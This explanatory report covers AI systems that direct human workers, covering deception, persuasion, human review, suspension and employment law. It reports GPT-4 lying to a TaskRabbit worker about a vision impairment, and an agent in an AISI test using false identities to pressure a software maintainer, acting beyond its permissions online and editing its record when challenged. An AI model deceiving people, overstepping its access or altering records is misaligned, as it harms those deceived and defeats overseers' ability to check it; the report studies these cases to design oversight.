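The best-known example of an AI lying to a hired worker dates from 2023. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, was testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. In one test, the model hired a man through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much people helped the model. Researchers told it to hire a human to open an account that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its clicks and described the screen to it. When the model planned to hand a puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that plan with a hint to ask the worker.

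The worker solved one puzzle. When a second arrived, he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then told him that it had a vision impairment. He sent the answer, but the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test to avoid bothering him further. The shorter description that Cox reported for Vice ended with the worker providing the results, which made the attempt sound successful.

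People chose the goal, the marketplace and the false name, while the model came up with the lie. The published log contains no instruction to lie, although ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its opening prompt. The lie counts as intentional under the test above because, in the model's reasoning, the excuse was a way to keep the worker's help. This worker was lied to after asking, whereas Luna told applicants the truth if they asked. This was a single run of a model that has long been surpassed, so it can't show how often AI systems lie to the people they hire. In its next study, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues' *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the group didn't give stuck models the kind of help it gave here.

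### False identities and a maintainer who refused

A newer case involved much less human help. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its own tests had tried to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

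In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

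Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence in pursuing the task. But the conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to complete within its limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent sometimes did the same with correct instructions.

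It is also uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison. If it believed the maintainer was part of an exercise, it wasn't trying to deceive a real person as a fraudster does, but the maintainer would have faced the same pressure.

For workplaces, the false identities matter more than the code. A worker who doubts an order may look for a second opinion, and in a large company she may know most of her colleagues only as names in an app. An AI supervisor that can create accounts could invent colleagues who agree with it. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists warned against approvals that depend on one person's judgement. A second approver is a sensible remedy, but the company has to make sure that this approver is a real person and not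 another account the agent controls.

The maintainer was also in a better position than most employees. He or she presumably knew the project well, and the agent had no control over the maintainer's income.

### How persuasive AI can be

An AI supervisor that argues well enough may not need false identities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI models with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

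In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals at major international competitions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

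The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

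A worker who asks the AI supervisor to justify an order may get more claims than she can check. If it gives Amina 37 claims, four of them false, and she has time to check two at random, she has only about a one-in-five chance of finding a false one. If the AI had to limit its reply to one checkable reason, she would know what to check. But the limit helps only if she does check, because the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as an expert.

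Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions and small donations, not obedience at work. People could end a conversation after the second exchange and lost nothing by disagreeing. When the persuader also controls pay or shifts, three things change. First, it no longer has to convince anyone, because a worker who fears losing a shift may obey an order she thinks is wrong. The company then can't tell from her compliance whether the explanation was any good, and an AI supervisor that learns from compliance may come to rely on hints about losing shifts.

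An AI supervisor can also make its own predictions come true, which a debater warning that a policy will cost people money can't do. If the supervisor tells Amina that slow workers tend to get fewer hours, it may be able to cut her hours itself, so she would be right to take the warning seriously even if no such pattern existed before.

Lastly, the AI supervisor can keep trying. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that WIRED's Reece Rogers hesitated over a $110 job from a RentAHuman agent, delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. The agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Rogers was free to ignore them, but an employee usually has to read her supervisor's messages. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That decline wouldn't protect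 Amina, because the AI supervisor needs to persuade her for only ten minutes to get an order carried out, and it can argue with her again the next day.

Workers may be harder to persuade than the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Amina knows her warehouse better than most people know British policy, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. She also knows that she is dealing with an AI, and the debt collectors studied by Tong and colleagues trusted feedback less when it was labelled as coming from an AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The persuaders in their own experiments were strangers, so the results may not apply to a supervisor whom workers have learned to trust or distrust.

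A company can reduce the pressure by keeping pay and shifts out of any conversation about a disputed order. It could also limit the AI supervisor to one reply and one reminder before the matter goes to a person. No experiment has tested these limits in a workplace.

### Checks for workers, marketplaces and employers

| Who | Check | Cases it can catch | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Compare the order with what she can see | Mistake, and some hijacks | The false fact concerns something out of sight |
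| Worker | Ask whether she is dealing with an AI, and what the task is for | Hidden AI and hidden purpose, if the system has merely left these out | The system lies, as GPT-4 did |
| Worker | Call a known person on a number she already has | Hijack, hidden AI, some mistakes | That person doesn't know or is part of the deception |
| Worker | Compare tasks with colleagues she has met | Split job, and hidden purpose if they heard different reasons | She works alone or through a marketplace |
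| Marketplace | Verify who is paying, and show that name and the posting channel | Hidden AI, in part | An agent uses the ordinary web form |
| Marketplace | Screen the wording of offers | Hidden purpose, if the wording is careless | Each offer looks innocent by itself |
| Marketplace | Examine all of one payer's offers together | Split job | The payer uses several accounts or sites |
| Employer | Have an ordinary program compare the AI supervisor's statements with the original records | Mistake | The records are wrong too |
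| Employer | Show a permanent notice that the supervisor is an AI, which the AI can't edit | Hidden AI | Orders arrive outside the app |
| Employer | Have a person read together all the assignments that serve one goal | Split job and hidden purpose | The AI supervisor decides which assignments belong together |
| Employer | Check each order against a signed record of what the AI supervisor may do | Hijack, if the order exceeds those powers | The outsider gives an order the AI supervisor is allowed to give |

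A worker hired for one errand has the fewest ways to check what she is told. She can refuse a task that has no stated purpose or requires her to use a false name or keep quiet, but she can't see the other parts of a split job. The marketplace is the only party in the table that might see all the parts, and it may not check them. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* requires people who post tasks to describe them accurately, but Amazon disclaims responsibility for screening those people. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Content & Acceptable Use Policy* bans fraud and impersonation on a similar site. Such rules give a marketplace grounds to remove an offer once someone finds it.

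RentAHuman advertises profile verification, proof of completed work and payment held in escrow. The first two mainly protect whoever is hiring. Escrow should protect workers, but one of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as an offer required, sent proof with his application, and heard nothing more. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore want the marketplace to require posters to pay or formally reject applicants before closing a task. They also want it to show the channel each task was posted through and require a person to approve risky offers.

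The employer's checks work only if the employer wants its workers to know the truth. If the supermarket company wants the old yoghurt sold, its reviewer will read all three assignments together and approve them. The company may be liable, but its liability won't help the clerks find out. They might still discover the plan by comparing their tasks, and they would then need someone outside the company to report it to, such as a food inspector.

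## How people check the AI supervisor

An employer that wants to know how its AI supervisor is performing still can't have someone read everything it writes. Amina's warehouse issues 480 assignments a day, and Joan, the manager and human reviewer, would need 16 hours to spend two minutes on each. The company therefore has to choose which decisions she sees, and when.

### Approve, sample or wait for an alert

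The AI supervisor may only recommend some instructions, such as heavy lifts and short-notice shift changes, and Joan approves these before they go out. It can send ordinary picking and packing orders without her approval, and she checks a random sample afterwards. This check comes too late to help a worker who has already received a wrong order, but it shows how often the software makes mistakes. Alerts cover events that can't wait for the next sample, such as a thermometer whose reading has stopped changing or three workers refusing the same instruction within an hour.

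Software can also request a human review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes agents that request human input when they are uncertain, and coordinating software that does so when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. An agent's own uncertainty is a weak trigger, because language models frequently misstate their confidence, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026). If an AI supervisor wrongly reports high confidence that the Leeds road is closed, it won't request a review. An ordinary program should therefore pick out the decisions that need approval, as it does for heavy lifts.

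*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight of AI in public services depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer, as well as on her competence. If Joan sees only the decisions that a rule has marked as risky, she can't discover which ones it has wrongly marked as safe, so her random sample should include decisions marked as safe.

### How much one reviewer can oversee

Span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can oversee effectively. Tomašev and colleagues report that it varies with the goal and the type of work, and that the best number depends on how much an organisation values reliability over low cost. They ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate.

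Joan's time limits how many of the warehouse AI's decisions she can check, and her workload is the number of checks multiplied by the time each takes. Counting agents would be misleading, because she has only one AI subordinate and it gives as many orders as several foremen. Suppose she has an hour a day for reviewing. Ten advance approvals at four minutes each would leave her 20 minutes, enough to check a sample of ten routine assignments at two minutes each. A chain of 100 such warehouses would issue 48,000 assignments a day, and checking 1% of them at the same pace would occupy two people full time.

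The mismatch is worst where tasks are easy to do and hard to verify, according to research cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The AI supervisor can write an assignment in a second, but Joan may have to walk to aisle 9 to see whether it makes sense. A second AI could do some of the checking, though the paper warns that it would face the same risks as the first and that noticing a problem doesn't prevent it. The second AI could safely suggest extra assignments for Joan to read, as long as its suggestions don't replace her random sample and it doesn't approve anything itself.

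Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers. In the warehouse, the AI supervisor might stop proposing changes that need approval once Joan has 15 waiting. Otherwise she would have to spend less time on each one to keep up.

### What a random sample can find

If 0.5% of assignments are wrong, a random sample of *n* assignments has a probability of 1 − 0.995ⁿ of containing at least one wrong assignment.

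| Share of assignments that are wrong | Share of errors Joan recognises | Chance that a sample of 100 reveals one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | 39% | 598 |
| 0.5% | Half | 22% | 1,197 |
| 0.01% | All | 1% | 29,956 |

In twenty working days the warehouse issues 9,600 assignments, of which about 48 would be wrong. If Joan checks a sample of 100, she will most likely find none of them. Finding no errors in 100 shows only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%, which could still mean 14 wrong assignments a day. If she recognises only half the errors, the limit rises to about 6%. The sample also has to be random, because if she reads only the assignments from her own shift, she learns nothing about the evenings.

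The last row of the table shows why sampling doesn't protect against rare, serious errors. Suppose one assignment in 10,000 sends somebody alone into an area with a gas leak. At 480 assignments a day, this happens about every 21 days. Joan would have to read every assignment for 62 days to have a 95% chance of finding a case, and by then it would probably have happened about three times.

Joan can do much better if these errors occur only in recognisably dangerous work. If that work makes up 2% of assignments, or about ten a day, she can read all of it in advance. Over the same 62 days she reads about 600 assignments instead of 30,000, has the same chance of finding the error, and finds it before anyone acts on it. This method fails if a dangerous assignment looks ordinary. Users in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents depart from users' expectations, expected more severe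 failures to be harder to notice. If they are right, Joan will recognise fewer than half of the errors that matter most.

The company can measure how many errors Joan catches by planting some in her queue and having an ordinary program withdraw them before they reach a worker. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have enough time. If Joan finds 18 of 20 planted errors on a quiet morning but only 10 of 20 in a normal week, she knows what to look for but has too much to read.

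### Why reviewers approve without checking

If one in 200 of an AI system's proposals is wrong and a proper check takes three minutes, a reviewer spends ten hours, on average, for each error there is to find. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000, that rises to 50 hours. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, concludes that motivating people to oversee an AI system becomes harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable.

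Joan, who reviews the AI supervisor's decisions, finds it easier to approve them than to refuse. An approval takes five seconds and nobody complains about it, but if she refuses, a lorry may leave late and she has to explain why. She may also lack the information she needs to spot a mistake. If her screen shows "Move Daniel to the evening shift" and an "Approve" button, but not Daniel's note about childcare, she can't find the mistake without searching another system.

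Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who receive frequent requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that reviewers also gradually lose the skills that oversight requires, because they no longer do the work themselves. They base their argument on other people's studies, some of which examined programmers rather than managers. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and adding friction to the approval process at important moments.

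For the few approvals Joan gives in advance, she could be required to write down one fact she checked, so that agreeing takes about as much effort as refusing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that where a company measures throughput, overriding the system must not harm a reviewer's career, and that reviewers' training should include cases known to be wrong.

### How often reviewers correct an algorithm

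A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that reviewers aren't checking. If the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer disagrees with it 1% of the time. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that prison officials in Catalonia disagreed in 3.2% of cases with RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether inmates will reoffend, although only 18% of those it rated as high risk did. These figures suggest that officials deferred a great deal, but they don't show how many ratings the officials should have changed, since a high-risk rating can be reasonable even if most inmates who receive one never reoffend.

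Experiments with planted errors are more informative. In their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system gave assessments that fitted the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the last. Some participants saw the AI's assessment before judging, and others judged first. Across two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, especially those who saw them before judging. For serious decisions, Joan's screen should therefore show her the facts and record her choice before showing the AI supervisor's proposal.

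Letting people correct an algorithm can do harm. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports that, in an online prediction task with 292 participants, people who could adjust recommendations were less likely to intervene in the least accurate ones. The option to adjust made them more willing to use the algorithm, but their decisions were less accurate.

Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who didn't respond to a claim. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. Dividing the task into separate legal requirements may have helped by giving them specific things to check. Joan could use a similar list for a heavy lift, covering the weight, the equipment, the route and the worker's known limits.

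These results vary too much to give a general rate at which human review catches errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool 70% of the time and others in which they frequently overrode such tools. Judges can also override a tool often without correcting its errors well, as Angelova and colleagues found with bail judges. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. None of these studies tested managers reviewing an AI's orders to staff, so a company will learn more by planting errors in its own AI's orders and seeing whether managers catch them.

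### Calling the AI an "employee"

What a company calls its AI may affect how carefully people check it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers randomly told each manager that the drafts came from an AI tool, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or from a human employee called Alex. The documents were identical in all three groups. The analysis covers 813 managers.

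Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts.

| Outcome for managers with AI agents on a chart | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, which penalises missed errors and false alarms | 0.44 | Down 0.07, or 16% |
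| Asked for another reviewer, at a possible cost to themselves | 50% | Up 22 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | Up 8 points |

*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), BCG's notice of a *Harvard Business Review* article, leaves out this restriction and gives the drop as 18% fewer errors identified. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) also presents the 18% as if it applied to managers in general, but the study found no such drop for most managers. The 18% figure itself may be correct, because the draft's results imply a drop of roughly that size in the share of errors caught. The 16% figure refers to the combined score.

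The subgroup was also small, with about 60 managers for each label if it made up 23% of the 813. The researchers randomly assigned managers to labels but not to organisations, so something else about these workplaces might explain the effect. They examined AI use, industry and company size, and none produced the same pattern.

Wiles interprets these managers' requests for another reviewer as passing the job on, or "kicking it down the road", as she puts it in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But the experiment rewarded managers for requesting one when they had caught fewer than half the errors, and in this subgroup the "AI employee" label seems to have made requests match performance better.

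*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. A company can follow both pieces of advice if it defines the agent's job without presenting the agent as a colleague. The warehouse can write down what its AI supervisor may do, call it "the assignment system" on Joan's screen, and show the name of the person responsible for it. This is an easy precaution, though the experiment didn't test whether the harm came from the name, the chart or the word "employee".

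### How a question can produce its own answer

A reviewer can also spoil a check by revealing the answer she expects. Language models tend to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Suppose Joan suspects that Daniel is unreliable and asks, "Don't you think Daniel is becoming a problem?" The AI supervisor searches his record for problems, finds some and recommends a warning. Joan takes this as independent confirmation of her suspicion, even though her question led to the recommendation.

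A leading question can make the AI supervisor's recommendation much less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when asked neutrally it recommends a warning in 90% of cases that deserve one and 20% of those that don't. If Joan initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Daniel deserves a warning, a recommendation to warn him should raise this to 82%. If her leading question increases the AI's rates to 95% and 80%, the same recommendation should raise her estimate only to 54%, but it will look just as convincing on the screen.

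The staff member who asked Luna whether an employee was "really the right fit" created this problem, and an agent can act on a much weaker suggestion. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, runs an experimental company staffed by AI agents as a personal project. In *The Employees Problem* (Kropp, 2026), he describes asking an agent, as a hypothetical, whether it would rather relay his messages to the AI chief executive or take the job itself. It immediately chose the job, and he announced that it would start the next day. In the same post, he warns about people who stop checking AI "employees" and resolves to default to his agents' judgment wherever possible.

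Joan should write down her own view before asking the system a neutral question, such as "List the late arrivals, the reasons given and any earlier warnings." For a serious decision, she could also ask one fresh copy of the system why Daniel should get a warning and another why he shouldn't. If each copy supports the side it was asked about, she shouldn't rely on either recommendation, although the facts they cite may still be useful. Whoever reviews the case later needs to see the exact wording of her questions.

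### Finding what the AI supervisor failed to do

Checking a sample of the AI supervisor's decisions can't reveal a decision it never made. Luna's unused handbook and an unanswered report of a leak don't appear in the list of assignments that Joan samples. To find such omissions, she has to start from a list of things that should have led to action and check which ones didn't.

| Start from | Look for |
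|---|---|
| The rules | Cases that met a rule's conditions but led to no action |
| Workers' reports and questions | Any without an answer, or closed without the worker's agreement |
| The calendar | Inspections, breaks and training that were due and didn't happen |
| The staff list | People who never get a popular shift, or always get the freezer |

An ordinary program can do most of the checking every night. If workers sent 60 hazard reports this month and the record contains 54 answers, the program can list the six reports that weren't answered. It can also list a rule that the AI supervisor never applied, even though people met its conditions 17 times. Joan then decides whether the AI supervisor or the rule was wrong. She also has to ask workers in person what they have reported, because a message that the app lost won't be on any list.

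To trace a decision afterwards, she needs a log. Reid and colleagues want one to capture each agent's actions, messages, intermediate outputs and relevant context, under an identity linked to a named owner. For an AI supervisor, it should hold:

- the assignment as the worker saw it, with the time and any later change
- the data the system used, and when each reading was taken
- the version of the model, its instructions and the rule or permission it applied
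- the worker's replies, and what happened in the end
- who reviewed the decision, what they saw and asked, how long they took and what they changed

The log should also include people's conversations, such as the warnings apparently missing from Luna's records. The AI supervisor may add to the log but must not be able to edit it, since the agent in AISI's test altered the record of its earlier activity when challenged. The supervisor's explanation of a decision is useful evidence but not proof, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it acts on.

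A complete log can still be unusable. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers finished cases and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. If Joan's deputy can't work out from the log in half an hour why Amina loaded the wrong pallet, the company should fix the log before it has to use it to investigate a serious accident.

### Suspending the AI supervisor

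Some events should lead to suspension at once: an order that puts someone in danger, signs that an outsider is giving instructions, or the loss of data that the AI supervisor needs for safety. Others should do so only when they reach a threshold. If the warehouse averages 2.4 confirmed wrong assignments a day, and the errors are independent, eight or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 300, so eight is a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate. Joan can also withdraw a single power, such as drawing up the rota, if the fault is confined to it.

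Reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, cancel its access to other software, reverse actions that haven't taken effect and switch to manual working. Reid and colleagues also want a shutdown to stop any sub-agents (helper programs the agent has started), which might otherwise keep running. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and reversals may not help with irreversible actions. In a warehouse, the more immediate problem is the orders already sent, because switching off the software doesn't stop Amina, who is halfway to bay 4 with a pallet. The app has to tell every worker which orders still stand, and Joan has to account for anyone in a dangerous area.

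Joan takes charge of the staff on the day shift, and her deputy takes charge in the evening. Both are named in advance. They can't write 480 assignments a day, so they divide the twelve workers into teams for deliveries, picking and loading, and give each team a goal. The warehouse will process fewer orders, and the company has to accept this beforehand or somebody will switch the software back on too early. Each hour, an ordinary program should print who is on site, which dangerous jobs are under way, which lorries are due and which reports are still open. Workers also need permission to do routine tasks without the AI, such as signing for a delivery.

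If an AI supervisor directs 100 people, their manager could not take over alone. The company has to keep enough people who know the work and let them practise, perhaps by running one shift a month without the AI. Someone with the authority to refuse a restart should repeat the cases that went wrong before deciding whether to turn the AI supervisor back on. It can then return with only the power to make recommendations.

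### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, people usually focus on the person who approved it. Elish calls an operator who is blamed despite having had little control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' errors, even though the equipment had given them confusing information.

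One objection is that operators with little control still have some, and may use it badly. If Joan had three minutes and the right information and clicked "Approve" without looking, calling her a crumple zone would excuse carelessness. Removing all blame would also take away one of her reasons to check. A few famous accidents also can't show how often operators with little control get blamed. The managers Wiles and colleagues studied shifted blame towards the AI instead. But they were judging their own responsibility, and an employer looking for someone to discipline after an accident may judge differently.

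A reviewer's responsibility for a harmful approval depends largely on what she could have done to prevent it. Suppose the company gives Joan one hour to review 200 approvals. She has 18 seconds for each, but checking them all properly would take ten hours. If one of them leads to an injury, whoever set that workload had more control over the outcome than she did. Her decision would be harder to defend if she had only 15 approvals to review in that hour.

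Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This tells people whom to call, but if the owner can only click "Approve", it can make them a crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar point about managers named as responsible for systems they don't understand and can't change. Before the company names Joan as the owner, it should give her the power to suspend the AI supervisor, reduce its output and demand repairs. If only the operations director can do these things, the screen should list him as the owner.

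## Who is legally responsible, and what workers are owed

No legal system recognises an AI system as a person, as JURIST points out. An AI supervisor can't own money, owe wages or appear in court, so a person or company has to be responsible for its orders. Calling the software independent doesn't change this. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to compensate him.

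### An employee, a driver and a stranger

Amina's case is the simplest. Her contract is with the warehouse company, which owes her wages, safe conditions and equal treatment whether Joan or the software gives the orders. Andon Labs owes the same to the staff at Andon Market, as their formal employer. If the AI supervisor tells Amina to lift a 60 kg crate alone and she injures her back, the company can't defend itself by saying that no human gave the order. The software's supplier may also be liable. In 2024 a US federal judge let a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday proceed, on the theory that the vendor had acted as an agent of the employers using its hiring software.

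It is less clear when a company must keep its AI supervisor's promises. Suppose the AI supervisor messages Amina that Sunday's shift pays double, and she works it. The company would probably have to pay the double rate, because it let the software make such offers and she had no reason to doubt this one. If the company had told staff beforehand that only Joan sets pay, Amina's claim to the double rate would be weaker, though she would still be owed her ordinary wages. A published list of the AI supervisor's powers is therefore useful legally as well as practically.

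A company that runs a ride-hailing app may deny that it employs its drivers. Their legal status affects whether they get a minimum wage, paid leave and protection from unfair dismissal. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. JURIST reports that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. France's highest court had changed its position in July 2025 after Uber altered its app, so a platform can change what it owes people by changing how its software directs them.

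JURIST argues that AI agents strengthen the case for classifying workers as employees, because few things specify a task as exactly as a machine that can't make exceptions. But specifying a result exactly is different from controlling the worker. A customer can ask a freelance photographer for a picture of one shop sign by 3 p.m. without becoming her employer. The case is stronger when the software also sets her route and price, ranks her against others and penalises her for refusing jobs.

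The third worker takes one errand from an agent on a site like RentAHuman. She has a contract with somebody, but she may not know who owns the agent or whom to ask for her money.

### Does an agent that hires strangers leave a legal gap?

JURIST argues that when an AI agent hires a worker, it is unclear who is legally responsible. A contract needs a party who meant to be bound, and an agent can't be that party. The candidates are the developer, the account holder and the marketplace, and each can claim that the others are responsible. Liability for harm is even harder to assign, because criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. An agent with a broad goal may write an unlawful instruction that its owner never saw and couldn't have predicted.

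JURIST gives the example of an agent told to find out everything about someone's daily routine. The agent pays three strangers, who don't know they are helping to stalk someone. One notes when that person leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and the third records which car is outside at night.

Contract law answers the first part of the argument fairly well. Courts don't require a human to have approved each agreement. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a person and an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if nobody reviewed it. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting, which countries may adopt, attributes a system's actions to whoever uses it for that purpose. Under this approach, the person who put the agent to work is the contracting party,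 even if that person didn't know about the task.

Agency law offers workers limited help here because it covers people who act for other people. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of that law, treats a computer program as a tool of its user. When a human agent hires a worker without revealing whom he works for, the worker can usually enforce the contract against the agent. A worker hired by software whose owner is hidden has no such fallback, so she has nobody to sue until she finds out who owns it.

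For wages, the gap in legal responsibility is therefore mostly a problem of identifying the owner. JURIST found that RentAHuman settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so a bank or card company should know who paid. A court could order the marketplace to disclose the name. But if getting that order costs a worker $400 and gives her a 60% chance of recovering $70, she would spend $400 to recover $42 on average. Making the marketplace pay whenever it can't identify the owner would solve this without changing contract law.

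Existing law also covers part of the apparent gap in responsibility for harm. If the owner wanted to stalk the victim, he is generally as guilty as if he had done the watching himself, because the law treats someone who commits a crime through unwitting people as the offender. The case is harder if the owner only asked the agent to check whether a contractor was reliable and the agent devised the surveillance by itself, because then perhaps neither he nor the three strangers had criminal intent. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, but this rule applies only if an employee committed a wrong, and software can't commit one.

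The victim would have to show that the owner was careless, for example because he gave the agent money to hire strangers and never read the tasks it gave them. Carelessness will become easier to show as incidents accumulate, since an owner can hardly call a well-known kind of failure unforeseeable. If the owner took reasonable care, though, the victim may get nothing from him, which leaves a gap, but a narrower one than JURIST describes.

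### The European Union's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) sets out what national laws must achieve. Until a country passes such a law, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Countries have until 2 December 2026 to pass one, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

That date has not yet passed, so there is no final list of compliant countries. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported earlier that Hungary had not yet started. *A window of opportunity at risk* reported that unions and employers' associations in Germany still disagreed about how to classify and regulate platform work. The EU institutions estimate that the directive should improve protection for more than 28 million people, according to the same article.

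If a platform appears to direct and control the work, the directive presumes an employment relationship. Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* stresses that the business then has to prove otherwise. The rules on automated decisions mostly protect self-employed people too, and they apply at three points:

- *Before work starts.* The platform has to explain in writing which automated systems it uses, what data they collect, and the main criteria behind their decisions, including how much each criterion counts. It may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use their data to predict whether they will join a union.
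- *While people work.* Trained staff have to oversee the systems, with the authority to override them and protection from punishment for doing so. At least every two years, the platform has to evaluate how the systems' decisions affect people, and involve workers' representatives.
- *After a decision.* A worker can ask a human contact for an explanation. If the platform restricts or closes an account or refuses payment, it owes written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. On request, it has to review the decision and reply within two weeks.

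Under the directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or take a decision that does equivalent harm. In the terms of the warehouse's table of powers, an AI supervisor could at most recommend a dismissal.

It is unclear whether the directive covers RentAHuman. It applies to services that organise work and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, so it excludes sites that only post listings. RentAHuman handles payment and proof of work, but an outside agent chooses the worker. National courts may have to decide whether the marketplace, the agent's owner or neither counts as the platform.

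### The EU's rules for other employers

Amina's company isn't a platform, so the AI Act matters more to her. It classes some workplace systems as "high-risk", including those that help decide on promotion or dismissal and those that monitor and evaluate workers. It also covers systems that allocate tasks, but only if they do so according to a person's behaviour, traits or characteristics. Software that picks Amina for the next pallet because she is the fastest is therefore covered, while software that gives it to whoever is free may not be. Most AI supervisors probably do at least one of the things the Act lists, because judging who did what usually involves monitoring.

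An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A worker seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

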